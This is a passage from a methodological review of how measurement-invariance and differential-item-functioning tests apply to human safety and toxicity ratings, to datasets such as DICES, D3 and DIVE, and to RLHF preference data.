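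On HarmBench, the Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 13 prompts and logistic regression flagged 17. Stewart and colleagues then estimated ability separately for three kinds of prompt: direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When they matched models on these narrower abilities, the flags fell to 1 and 2, respectively. Matching on a score that mixes several latent variables can therefore produce apparent DIF. For example, if two models with the same overall score handle copyright differently, the copyright prompts seem to favour one developer. But the narrower scores come from the same prompts being tested and can absorb a real difference between developers, so the drop does not prove that the 13 prompts were sound.

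Stewart and colleagues also compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. The closed models averaged 0.776 and the open models 0.507, yet no prompt showed DIF. The open models did worse on each prompt by about as much as their lower estimated ability predicted. We would see this pattern if open models really are less ready to refuse, but also if something unrelated to refusal made every prompt equally harder for them.

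### Anchor items

Suppose an item is d logits harder in group B. Under the Rasch model, the probability of a safe answer in B is then σ(θ − b − d). If d is the same for every item, this equals σ((θ − d) − b), which describes a group with no DIF whose latent values are all lower by d. Both descriptions predict the same answers, so collecting more data cannot show which is correct. The same problem arose with the harsher raters who passed the scalar test.

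Analysts get round it with anchor items, for which they assume that d is 0. A bad anchor misplaces everything else, as a five-item example from Wallin and Huang shows. With the signs reversed so that a positive d means a harder item, the true shifts are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. An analyst who picks the fifth item as the anchor sets its shift to 0, which lowers all the others by 0.8:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Change in B's estimated mean |
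|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shifts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Item 5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

The three sound items now seem to favour B, the worst item seems sound, and B seems less robust than it is. The fit to the data is identical with either anchor. The answers determine how items shift relative to each other, but not which items moved. The fifth item becomes 0.8 logits harder compared with the first, whichever anchor the analyst uses.

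The analyst needs sound anchors to test items for DIF, but has to test items for DIF to find them. Every solution to this problem requires an assumption about the shifts. Some analysts test each item against all the others, which assumes that shifts in opposite directions roughly cancel. Others use purification, dropping the flagged items and repeating the test until the list stops changing. This works only if the remaining items are sound. A third option is to take the median shift as zero. This gives the right answer in the example because three of the five items are sound, but if three had moved by 0.8, the median would be 0.8 and the analyst would flag the two sound ones. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, point out that analysts cannot check whether their choice of anchors worked in real data.

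Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared prompts across ten languages. Purification left them with no anchors, so they instead used the 40 prompts with the lowest average Lord's chi-square. They tested this rule on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had shifted. When half the prompts had shifted, with equal numbers in each direction, about 4 per cent of the chosen anchors were prompts that had shifted. When half had shifted in the same direction, 60 per cent were, which is worse than choosing at random. When a quarter had shifted in the same direction, 8 per cent were. One-sided shifts are plausible, since a translator who softens one violent request may well soften many.

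### Adding the rater

When people rate a model's replies, each rating depends on the reply, the question and the rater. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989, has a term for each. For a scale with ordered categories it can be written as

log(P of category k / P of category k − 1) = θ − b + s − t

Here θ is the harmfulness of the reply, rather than a trait of the respondent. The difficulty b depends on the question, since raters agree less readily that a text calls for violence than that it is disrespectful. The threshold t separates two neighbouring categories, and s is the rater's severity. If a rater is equally likely to choose either category, adding one logit of severity raises the chance of the more harmful one to 73 per cent. Papers differ on the sign of the severity term. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) subtracts it, so a rater with high "severity"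 in its results flags less.

Sachdeva and Boudol use 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated on ten questions about hatefulness. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues that raters who differ greatly in severity should disagree about the same comment, and that each rater's own consistency is what matters. High agreement, the usual test of quality for such data, may only mean that the raters share a bias.

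To test invariance, the analyst adds a term for each combination of rater group and question:

log(P of category k / P of category k − 1) = θ − b + s − t − d

If d is 0 for every question, the questions work the same way in both groups, even if one group is more severe on average. If d for "dehumanizing" is −0.5 in group B, B's raters choose that label more readily than their general severity predicts. Sachdeva and Boudol, whose raters are language models, fit a similar term for each rater. When raters answer only one question about each reply, the replies can serve as the items. Each combination of group and reply then has its own extra term, which shows whether the group finds that reply more harmful than its general severity predicts.

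The basic model assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each applies the same severity throughout. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes extensions that relax these assumptions. These extensions matter if one group's answers vary more than the other's.

Even when the model fits well, the meaning of severity is open to interpretation. In *VetScore* (2026), students and practitioners rated the potential harm of claims in answers to veterinary questions. Their thresholds differed substantially but systematically, and the paper concludes that they used the scale differently rather than inconsistently. It also interprets severity as sensitivity to potential harm. That is a separate claim, because a vet who worries more about harm and one who simply prefers high numbers can get the same estimate of s.

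### When DIF is bias

An item with DIF is biased only if the cause of the shift lies outside the construct. Henninger and colleagues give the example of a mathematics question with instructions in English, which may be harder for pupils whose native language is not English. If the test is meant to measure mathematics, the question is biased. If the test is meant to select students for an engineering course taught in English, reading the instructions is arguably part of what it should measure, even though the value of d is the same.

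In safety ratings, it is harder to decide what belongs to the construct. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) distinguishes the true severity of harmful content from the severity a particular rater perceives. Trained raters follow detailed guidelines about what is unsafe, while crowd raters give their own view. A rater's own values bias the score if it is meant to reflect the guidelines, but not if it is meant to capture harm as people see it.

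Suppose an assistant helps a user write a poem mocking the king. Raters in a monarchy call the reply unsafe more often than raters in a republic who are just as severe about everything else. Some of them may feel that mocking the king is harmful in itself, and others may be thinking of the prison sentence the user could face. Both groups are judging harm as they see it, so the DIF they produce is not bias. But if the translator chose a word for "unsafe" that is closer to "forbidden", some raters will answer a question about the law instead, and the DIF they produce is bias. The analyst sees only one d for the poem, and a single rater may have had all three considerations in mind.

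Wallin and Huang recommend reviewing the item's content and holding cognitive interviews, in which respondents explain how they understood the item. An interviewer could probably distinguish a rater who feared for the user from one who was thinking only about the law. The evaluator would still have to decide whether punishment by the state counts as harm from the assistant's reply.

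## How groups of raters use harm scales

Researchers who study harm ratings more often test whether groups give different ratings than whether they use the scale in the same way. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three pools of American raters label the same online comments. One pool identified as African American, another as LGBTQ and the third as neither. The pools' labels differed by more than chance would explain on comments about these identities. But the labels alone cannot show whether one pool saw more toxicity or used the label more readily.

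### Age, personality and two posts

Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, ran the full sequence of invariance tests on hate-speech ratings. Ten experts helped them write 39 statements about a post, such as that it encourages violence or criticizes people falsely. Factor analysis cut these to 13 statements measuring five latent variables, including violent tendency and groundless accusation. The survey used one hateful post and one neutral post, and 170 people took part. Sang and Stanton compared the 143 people aged 18 to 33 with the 27 who were older. They also split the raters at the median on each of five personality traits. The table gives the result for age on the whole questionnaire, and for conscientiousness on the three statements about violence:

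| Step | Age: rise in chi-square (df) | p | Conscientiousness: rise in chi-square (df) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 8.81 (8) | .36 | 0.74 (2) | .69 |
| Scalar | 4.41 (8) | .82 | 6.13 (2) | .047 |
| Strict | 43.99 (13) | < .001 | 13.67 (3) | .003 |

Only strict invariance failed across age groups. Sang and Stanton's tests don't support their conclusion that older raters hold different beliefs about posts that advocate violence or make groundless accusations. A difference in beliefs would appear in the latent means, which the tests allow to differ, or in the intercepts, where invariance held. Strict invariance failed because the spread of answers around the model's predicted values differed between age groups, which can still distort a comparison of percentages.

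The passed tests are also weak evidence. The configural model estimates 49 parameters in each group, and the older group had only 27 people, so the tests could easily have missed unequal loadings or intercepts. Conscientiousness narrowly failed the scalar step, but with five traits and several sets of statements to test, we would expect an occasional result like that by chance.

### Who the comment is about

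Two posts are too few to show whether a group's standard changes with the content. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of 50,000 social media comments, which Sachdeva and Boudol later used. About four American crowd workers rated each comment on ten questions about matters such as respect, humiliation and violence. Kennedy and colleagues then used a many-facet Rasch model to remove the effect of each rater's severity from the comment's score, so that lenient raters would not make a comment seem milder.

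This correction gives each rater one severity for all comments. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) tested whether a rater's severity depends on whom a comment targets. They use "annotator identity sensitivity" to mean that people from one identity group are more likely than other raters to give a comment a particular label. They avoid the word "bias" because there is no agreed correct label for comparison.

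They fitted the Rasch model once to 19,686 ratings of comments about Black people and once to 7,333 ratings of comments about white people. They kept the difficulty of the ten questions the same in both, which put the results on one scale. Each of the 4,276 people who had rated both kinds of comment then had two severities. If s is higher for raters who see hate more readily, the difference is

lean = s for comments about Black people − s for comments about white people

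The median lean was 0.35 among Black raters, which means the typical Black rater's odds of giving a more hateful rating were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted a Black person as when it targeted a white person. Among white raters, the median lean was −0.03, which corresponds to odds 0.97 times as high. Raters in both groups varied widely. The lean also differed by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not detectably by income or education.

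A further model covered eight racial categories, with 55,603 ratings and an extra term for each of the 64 combinations of rater and target. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters all rated comments about their own group as significantly more hateful. Latinx raters did not, although the data included many of their ratings. When Sachdeva and colleagues instead gave each individual a separate term, most of the terms were indistinguishable from zero. Each person had rated only about 20 comments, so this result is weak evidence about how common such tendencies are among individuals.

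If we treat the comments as items, this analysis tests for uniform DIF. It found some, since a rater group's severity on one set of comments does not predict its severity on another. The analysis held the difficulties of the ten questions equal, so it did not test whether the questions work alike in each group. It also did not test for unequal loadings, because the Rasch model assumes that every question discriminates equally well. One comment about a Black person, rated by more than 50 people, suggests that the questions should be tested separately. Black raters found it more insulting and humiliating than white raters did, but the two groups agreed about how violent it was.

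The extra terms could also mean either that Black raters recognize insults other people miss, or that they see the same insults and apply a stricter standard. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend training majority raters towards the sensitivity of minority raters, who have experience of the harm. The model's results cannot justify that choice, because white raters were also more sensitive to comments about their own group. The recommendation depends on a judgement about whose experience should count, which Sachdeva and colleagues make openly.

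### Similar averages, different cues

Two groups can give the same average rating and still respond to different things. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, tested for this in the same corpus with 44,813 records of a person rating a comment about people of colour. They summarized each comment's wording in 62 numbers and predicted its hate score from those numbers, the rater's race (white or not), and the product of race with each number. These products show whether the same wording goes with different scores for white and non-white raters.

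White raters and raters of colour gave almost the same mean score (0.07 and 0.03, on a scale with a standard deviation of 2.3). Yet adding the interaction terms improved the prediction significantly and explained 1.9 per cent of the remaining variance. High scores were more closely associated with open hostility, such as the vocabulary of attack and disease, when the rater was white, and with material that depends on context when the rater was a person of colour.

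Suppose half of all comments are open threats and half are veiled insults. Group A rates threats at 4 and insults at 2, and group B rates both at 3. Both groups average 3, so correcting for average severity would change nothing. But if a moderator removes all the threats, the average falls to 2 in group A and stays at 3 in group B. This resembles a metric failure, in which unequal loadings make the ratings move by different amounts when the content changes.

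The likeness is incomplete because a loading connects an answer to a latent value rather than to wording. Group B might see more hate in veiled insults than group A does, but report the hate it sees in the same way. The scale would then be invariant even though the groups differ in perception.

A more serious weakness of the analysis is the score it predicts. In *hatespeech 3-class column*, a discussion on the dataset's web page, one of the corpus's creators explains that the score combines the answers of everyone who rated the comment and adjusts for their severity. The analysis therefore assigns the same score to two people who disagree completely about a comment, so we can learn very little from the nearly equal means about how the two groups rated. Each person contributes about a quarter of a typical comment's score, so a real difference between the groups could slightly affect it, but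 so could chance differences in which comments each group received.

Ostrowicki and Plisiecki acknowledge that they treated the records as independent even though the same comments and raters recur, which makes the result look more certain than it is. When they summarized the wording with another language model, the products were still significant but pointed to different vocabulary. Testing whether the loadings differ would require repeating the analysis with each rater's own answers.

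### Flagging unsafe conversations in DICES

DICES, an AI safety dataset, includes 990 conversations rated in the United States and India, and a smaller set, DICES-350, in which 123 raters from several ethnic groups each judged all 350 conversations. Raters answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to 24 detailed questions about topics such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. Because all the DICES-350 raters judged the same conversations, differences between groups cannot come from differences in what they read.

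Before comparing groups on one safety score, an analyst needs evidence that the questions share a latent variable. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues examined six summary questions using a subset of 5 raters and 100 conversations. They conclude that the questions measure several distinct things. Their main evidence is a component that accounts for 27 per cent of the variance the Rasch model leaves unexplained. By a guideline they cite, a further dimension becomes a concern when its eigenvalue reaches 2, or as much variance as two questions. With six questions, 27 per cent is an eigenvalue of only about 1.6, which is below that threshold.

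They also read the slightly negative average correlation between the residuals (−0.14) as a sign that raters treat some harms as opposites. But six questions that fit a Rasch model perfectly would average about −0.2. So the configural question is still open even for raters as a whole, and five people are too few to compare groups. The analysis does show how much individuals can differ, since the five raters' severities spanned 2.49 logits.

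A many-facet Rasch analysis from 2025 compared ethnic groups on 36,400 judgements, from 104 raters who each judged the 350 conversations. The 21 Asian raters marked 39.1 per cent of conversations unsafe, the 25 white raters 28.7 per cent, and the 58 others 33.9 per cent. After allowing for differences between individual raters and between conversations, the model put white raters 1.05 logits below Asian raters (standard error 0.47, p = .025). This comparison depends on only 46 people, despite the large number of judgements. The analysis found no clear differences by age or gender.

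The gap also seems to vary by topic. The model included interactions between race and topic, so with the usual coding the figure of 1.05 applies to the baseline topic, gender and sexuality. The gap was 0.68 logits smaller for health, though this difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level (p = .076). Raters who were neither Asian nor white flagged relatively more conversations on miscellaneous topics (p = .013). If these differences are real, a single severity correction for each group cannot make the ratings comparable, just as with comments about different racial groups.

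The analysis reports its percentages as detection rates, which suggests that a higher figure means better performance. But experts had judged 40 per cent of the conversations benign, and by their standard a rater who flags one of those has not detected any harm. The Rasch model gives each conversation one level of harmfulness for all raters, so it cannot show whether Asian raters perceived more harm or were more willing to call a conversation unsafe.

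Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write that models of this kind can separate the true quality of an AI system's output from raters' severity and centrality, the habit of staying near the middle of the scale. The separation works if everyone perceives the same quality. If groups perceive different amounts of harm, the model will treat part of that difference as rater behaviour and remove it.

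The expert labels could narrow the possible explanations. If Asian raters flagged more conversations at every level of harm, including the benign ones, a plausible explanation would be that they use the label more readily. If they flagged more only among conversations that the experts considered harmful, they would be finding harm that other raters missed. An evaluator would still have to accept the experts' standard to call either group biased.

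The 2025 analysis also simulated teams by drawing raters from the real data 500 times. Mean reliability, calculated from agreement between pairs of raters, rose from 62.2 per cent in teams of three to 70.3 per cent in teams of ten. Only two of the twelve team compositions reached 70 per cent. One had four Asian raters, three white raters and three others, and the other had three Asian raters, two white raters and three others. More diverse teams were more reliable (r = 0.58), but they tended to be larger, so the correlation doesn't show that diversity helped. High agreement also wouldn't show that the groups use the scale in the same way.

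### Responsiveness to severity

An evaluator may also want to know whether a group's higher scores go with worse content. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* proposes a measure of this and applies it to AI-generated images. Crowd raters scored each image, together with its prompt, from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Five trained raters also labelled it safe or unsafe using written guidelines. The study divides the crowd raters into 30 groups by ethnicity, age and gender, and uses the most common score within a group as that group's score for an image.

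The calculation starts from a reference that says which images are unsafe, here the trained raters' labels. For each score from 0 to 4, the analyst finds the share of images with that score that the reference calls unsafe. If the group is responsive, the share should climb with every step up the scale. The *monotonic precision area* adds up these climbs. It compares the share at each score with the highest share reached so far at each point lower down, sums the differences and divides by the largest possible total, which is 6 on a five-point scale. Two invented groups show the effect:

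| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Monotonic precision area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 0.67 |
| Group B | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 0.53 |

In group B, a 3 is no worse a sign than a 1, so the middle of its scale carries no information about severity.

The *weighted recall area* measures how well the group separates unsafe images from safe ones:

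Σ P(score below s | safe) × P(score = s | unsafe)

where the sum runs over the scores s. This is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as failures. The final measure is the harmonic mean of the two areas, which stays low if either of them is low. For sexual content, Latinx raters had a precision area of 0.34 and a recall area of 0.62, for a harmonic mean of 0.44. The other four ethnic groups had harmonic means between 0.50 and 0.53.

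Across all the images, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest precision areas, but their recall areas were close to everyone else's. They told safe from unsafe about as well as others did, but their finer gradations matched the guidelines less closely. When the study replaced the trained raters with a reference built from the rest of the crowd, Black groups had the lowest values on both areas. The study suggests that the guidelines cover harms to marginalized groups better than the crowd's collective judgement does. On a second dataset, of 107,620 comments rated for toxicity, groups for whom religion was important had lower precision areas, and groups aged 18 to 24 had the highest harmonic means.

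The weighted recall area is closer to a loading than the precision area is. On the toxicity data, its correlation with the discrimination parameter from item response theory was above 0.7, while the precision area's was below 0.1. But a loading relates answers to a latent variable inferred from those answers, while both areas relate them to an outside reference. A group can therefore have a high loading and low responsiveness if its scores consistently follow its own idea of harm. The study presents this as an advantage over item response theory, which places all raters on a common scale and treats departures from it as error.

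A low precision area can have several causes. Unlike a loading, the precision area depends on where raters place their thresholds. If one group reserves the score of 4 for extreme images, the share of unsafe images changes at several scores, even if both groups perceive every image alike. Disagreement within a group may also lower the area, since it makes the most common score more erratic. East Asian and Latinx raters, who had the lowest precision areas against the guidelines, also had the lowest internal agreement of the five ethnic groups. The measure is therefore only an approximate test of metric invariance, and it does not test whether two groups give the same score to equally severe content.

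The study warns against using the measure to exclude groups that score low, but recommends selecting the most responsive raters within each group. With the trained raters' labels as the reference, this selection would favour people who already agree with the guidelines, so the ratings would make the groups look more alike than they are.

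## What a pooled safety label hides

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually settle disagreement between raters by majority vote. One comment in the D3 dataset of offensiveness ratings expresses disgust at the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from one group of countries found it offensive, but all five raters from another group did. A majority vote of all 13 labels the comment "safe", and anyone who sees only that label cannot tell that the groups disagreed.

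Saakyan and colleagues tried to estimate how common such items are. They needed datasets that record both the raters' demographics and where they come from, but among 1,062 candidate records they found only eight, including D3, DICES-990 and PRISM.

### Grouping raters by national values

D3 has raters from 21 countries but only about 30 ratings per item, too few to compare the countries one by one. Saakyan and colleagues therefore grouped countries using the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places each country on two axes based on its people's answers to the World Values Survey. The survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the axis from traditional to secular values as measuring how important religious doctrine is in a society, and the axis from survival to self-expression values as measuring how free people are from family obligations when they plan their lives. Researchers dispute whether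 the axes are comparable across countries.

The map also groups countries into cultural zones, such as Confucian and Latin America. The zones follow values and history more than geography, so the Philippines belongs to the Latin America zone. Saakyan and colleagues used the zones to predict ratings. They needed larger groups to compare ratings of single items, so they divided the map into four quadrants by whether a country scores above or below zero on each axis. One quadrant, for example, combines secular with self-expression values.

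A quadrant can contain very different countries, and a rater may not share the typical values of their country. In *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), the study that collected D3, the raters also answered 36 questions about their moral values. The researchers grouped raters with similar values into six clusters. The mix of clusters varied by region, but the clusters did not match the regions one to one.

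### Cultural zone as a predictor

Raters differ in severity and items differ in harmfulness, so Saakyan and colleagues used multilevel models, which estimate both kinds of variation along with the effects of group membership:

rating = average + zone + demographics + rater + item + error

For yes-or-no labels, the same terms predict the log odds of "unsafe". The demographics are age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. If zone matters beyond these demographics, the full model should fit better than one without zone. It did in six of the eight datasets, and adding zone reduced the unexplained variance between raters by an average of 4.64 per cent across all eight.

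That average depends heavily on CulturalFrames, a set of stereotype ratings for generated images, where the reduction was 18.5 per cent. The other seven datasets average about 2.7 per cent. The zone effect in CulturalFrames may partly come from the images, because raters from each culture judged their own set. PRISM has the same weakness, because its participants rated their own conversations. The other four datasets with a significant result are stronger evidence, because raters from different countries judged the same items. In these, accounting for zone reduced the variance between raters by 1.1 to 6.5 per cent. Knowing a rater's zone improves the prediction a little, but most of the variation is between people who share both a zone and a demographic profile.

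The two exceptions have likely explanations. One is a hate-speech dataset in which 97 per cent of the raters came from a single zone. The other is DIVE, a set of image ratings from people born in 50 countries who live in Britain or the United States. Zone predicted their ratings on its own but added nothing once the model included ethnicity, age and gender, perhaps because ethnicity and country of birth overlap.

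### Items that only one quadrant finds unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues call an item culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant considers it unsafe. A small group of raters gives only a rough idea of what its quadrant thinks, so they calculate a probability instead of counting votes. They start by treating every possible unsafe rate in the quadrant, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely. If k of n raters then call the item unsafe, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). The share of this distribution above one half is

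H = P(more than half the quadrant finds the item unsafe)

The sensitivity score of a quadrant is the probability that it finds the item unsafe and the others do not:

S = H × (1 − H) of each other quadrant

An item counts as sensitive if S exceeds 0.5. A quadrant needs at least three raters to enter the calculation, and they generally must not all share one gender, age group or ethnicity.

For the comment about the Catholic Church, the quadrant where 0 of 8 raters objected has H = 0.5⁹, or 0.002. The quadrant where 5 of 5 objected has H = 1 − 0.5⁶, or 0.984. The score is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98.

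Another published example is a post from CREHate that praises Uganda for its fight against homosexuality. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) introduced CREHate with labels from Australia, Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Africa. In the secular, self-expression quadrant, 11 of 15 raters found the post harmful, compared with 1 of 5 in the secular, survival quadrant. The score is about 0.86. A vote over all 20 raters gives the pooled label "harmful", which hides the view of the group that found the post acceptable.

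About 10 per cent of items passed the threshold of 0.5, and about 3 per cent passed a threshold of 0.7. The table leaves out the hate-speech dataset whose raters came mostly from one zone. That dataset had only nine usable items.

| Dataset | Average raters per item | Quadrants | Sensitive at 0.5 | Sensitive at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 32 | 4 | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| DICES-990 | 52 | 2 | 13.1% | 7.5% |
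| CREHate | 26 | 3 | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| D3 | 30 | 4 | 10.9% | 3.4% |
| Severity of harmful topics | 742 | 3 | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Saakyan and colleagues call the 10 per cent a false negative rate, meaning unsafe items that a rater pool without the objecting quadrant would label safe. But a false negative rate is normally a share of the unsafe items, and this is a share of all items. The score also misses some disagreements. If two quadrants each have an H of 0.9 and the other two are near zero, neither objecting quadrant can score above 0.09, even though raters in two of the four quadrants object.

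### Flags that arise by chance

Suppose 30 per cent of people in each of two quadrants would call an item unsafe, and three raters from each quadrant judge it. A quadrant's H is then 0.06, 0.31, 0.69 or 0.94, depending on whether none, one, two or three of its raters object. The score exceeds 0.5 if two raters object in one quadrant and none in the other, or if three object in one and at most one in the other. About 17 per cent of such items would therefore seem culturally sensitive even though the quadrants don't differ. The score exceeds the stricter threshold of 0.7 only if three raters object in one quadrant and none in the other, which happens about 2 per cent of the time.

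Most real items have more raters than this, but the raters are spread unevenly across groups. The comment about the Church had 8 raters in one group and 5 in the other, which gives a chance rate of 13 per cent at the 0.5 threshold. The post about Uganda had 15 and 5, and its chance rate is 18 per cent, because the smaller group is still only five people. This is less of a problem for DICES-990, where an even split would give each quadrant 26 raters and a chance rate of about 2 per cent.

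Larger groups do not prevent chance flags on items that divide people evenly. If half of each quadrant would call an item unsafe, each quadrant's majority depends on chance, and even 26 raters against 26 produce a flag about 32 per cent of the time. Evenly divided items are common in D3 because Davani and colleagues drew half the comments from those likely to cause disagreement. Saakyan and colleagues also count any rating above the lowest as unsafe, and by that standard each D3 quadrant found between about 37 and 60 per cent of the items unsafe. An item that only 10 per cent of people would call unsafe produces a chance flag about 4 per cent of the time, even with three raters in each group.

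The true share of sensitive items could therefore be well below 10 per cent, and the share in ordinary safety data may differ. Saakyan and colleagues warn on their project page that each quadrant has few raters per item. An analyst could estimate the number of chance flags by shuffling the quadrant labels among each item's raters and recalculating the scores.

Chance does not explain all of the disagreement, though. In DICES-990, the score flagged 107 conversations that only the Indian raters found unsafe and 23 that only the American raters did. The two groups were similar in size, so chance alone should have produced about equal numbers. The Indian raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe, at least when it was near the dividing line.

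### What a difference between zones means

The multilevel models give each zone a single shift across all items. This shift may reflect perceived harm, a stricter standard or a preference for higher numbers, as with a single rater's severity. The models have no terms for combinations of zone and item, so they do not test for DIF.

The sensitivity score is computed for each item, but against a fixed threshold of 50 per cent. Suppose raters in one quadrant are one logit more severe on every item. If 10 of 26 raters in the milder quadrant call an item unsafe, about 16 of 26 would do so in the more severe one, for a score of about 0.77. The item counts as "culturally sensitive" only because it lies near the threshold. A DIF test would not flag it, because the general difference in severity accounts for the whole gap.

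Answering habits also seem to differ between regions in D3. All its comments are in English, and raters could choose "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose this for about 6 per cent of comments, against 2 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese cultural sphere. Americans are unlikely to understand English comments less well, but they may be more willing to admit confusion, or may notice references that others overlook. Davani and colleagues removed these answers, but if some raters guessed instead of choosing this option, their guesses are still in the data.

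DIVE allows a more direct check on scale use. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked 637 people how harmful they found an image and how harmful others would find it, on the same five-point scale. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was 0.57 on the personal question and 0.53 on the question about others. For women compared with men, the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.52. A preference for high numbers should affect both questions about equally, so the narrower gap on the question about others suggests that part of the difference reflects what people personally find harmful. This is only suggestive, because raters gave higher scores on the question about others, and the size of a gap can depend on where the scores fall on the scale.

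Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three reasons why raters disagree about safety: they misunderstand the task, the policy is ambiguous, or they hold different values. For example, a rater who misunderstands the task may judge the user's message as well when asked to judge only the chatbot's reply. Their method fits a simple model to each rater's labels, using 483 concepts such as ammunition, to show which content leads that person to answer "unsafe". They applied it to DICES and found differences between demographic groups that a majority label would hide. The method helps show which content raters disagree about, but the same concept can matter to one rater because of their values and to another because they misread the instructions. Oesterling and colleagues also point out that clarifying an ambiguous policy often means choosing between values.

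### Image safety in DIVE

Rastogi and colleagues also examined pooled labels directly, using 1,000 images and about equal numbers of raters from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. To imitate an ordinary evaluation, they drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, then averaged each set. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images that the group flagged and the others passed in at least half the draws. Among 450 images that might involve bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters passed.

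Repeating the draw 100 times offers less protection against chance than it seems to. Each image has only about six raters from any one ethnic group, so a draw of five picks nearly the same people every time. If those six happened to be unusually strict about an image, every draw would reflect it.

Pooling experts' ratings does not remove the problem. Rastogi and colleagues compared the majority label of five trained raters with two automatic safety classifiers. All three rated 307 of the 450 possible bias images as safe. They missed many images that the diverse raters considered harmful, more often for bias than for sexual content. This comparison probably exaggerates the usual rate of misses, because Rastogi and colleagues had chosen images on which the trained raters disagreed and used the higher of each person's two harm scores.

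### Language models in place of raters

Recruiting raters from every quadrant is expensive, so Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could predict a quadrant's judgement. They fine-tuned two small models on ratings from DICES-990, CREHate and D3, and prompted two others, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, with a description of each quadrant's values. On D3, the only one of these datasets with all four quadrants, the models did not consistently beat a rule that always answers "unsafe". The models were small or ran with little reasoning, so stronger ones may do better. The labels they had to predict were also noisy. If 40 per cent of a quadrant would call an item unsafe, a majority of three raters will still call it unsafe 35 per cent of the time, and a model that correctly predicts the quadrant's majority view will then be marked wrong.

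Describing a person to the model can even make its answers less like those of the person's group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with human ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. Without a profile, the models' answers were closest to those of white and college-educated raters. Adding a demographic profile moved the answers towards the ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. The effect appeared in models trained to follow instructions but not in their base versions. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also found that such profiles often fail for the groups they are supposed to represent. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), different profiles produced very similar answers, and the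 models labelled too much content harmful whichever profile they were given.

Models may be more useful for recognizing harms that depend on local knowledge. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son et al., 2026) includes image prompts that seem innocent to outsiders but are offensive in one region, for example because they involve a gesture that is insulting there. A model playing an expert on that region rated these prompts 0.82 points more harmful, on a scale from 0 to 10, than the same model without a regional role. The two scores differed by only 0.02 on prompts whose harm is obvious anywhere, so the role did not simply make the model rate everything as more harmful. Native speakers had confirmed that the regional prompts were harmful in their region, but the experiment did not test whether the model's scores matched the distribution of local opinion.

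Saakyan and colleagues had some success with a more limited task, picking out the items that people from several quadrants should judge. They trained the two small models to distinguish 485 culturally sensitive D3 comments from 485 that every quadrant considered safe. The better model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed items and false alarms, was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for labelling every comment sensitive. Models trained on D3 did not do well on CREHate or DICES-990. They may also have learned to recognize borderline comments rather than cultural differences, since nearly every sensitive comment drew some objections and the safe ones drew few.

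## Preference data and different readings of helpfulness

Much of the human feedback used to train chatbots consists of choices rather than ratings. A person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers often convert these choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward of a reply. If both replies have the same reward, raters pick A half the time, and if A's reward is one unit higher, they pick it 73 per cent of the time. The formula is the Rasch model with the reward of a rival reply in place of an item's difficulty. Training adjusts the reward model's rewards until the formula predicts the recorded choices as well as possible.

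In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind RLHF: each person holds a preference between the replies being compared, the task captures that preference, and pooling many people's choices recovers the true signal when they disagree. Researchers in pluralistic alignment already dispute the third assumption, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the field has neglected the first two.

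Choices have an advantage over ratings because a rater's severity cancels out. Someone who thinks poorly of every reply lowers r(A) and r(B) by the same amount and still picks the same one. But using choices doesn't correct for differences in the criteria that groups judge by.

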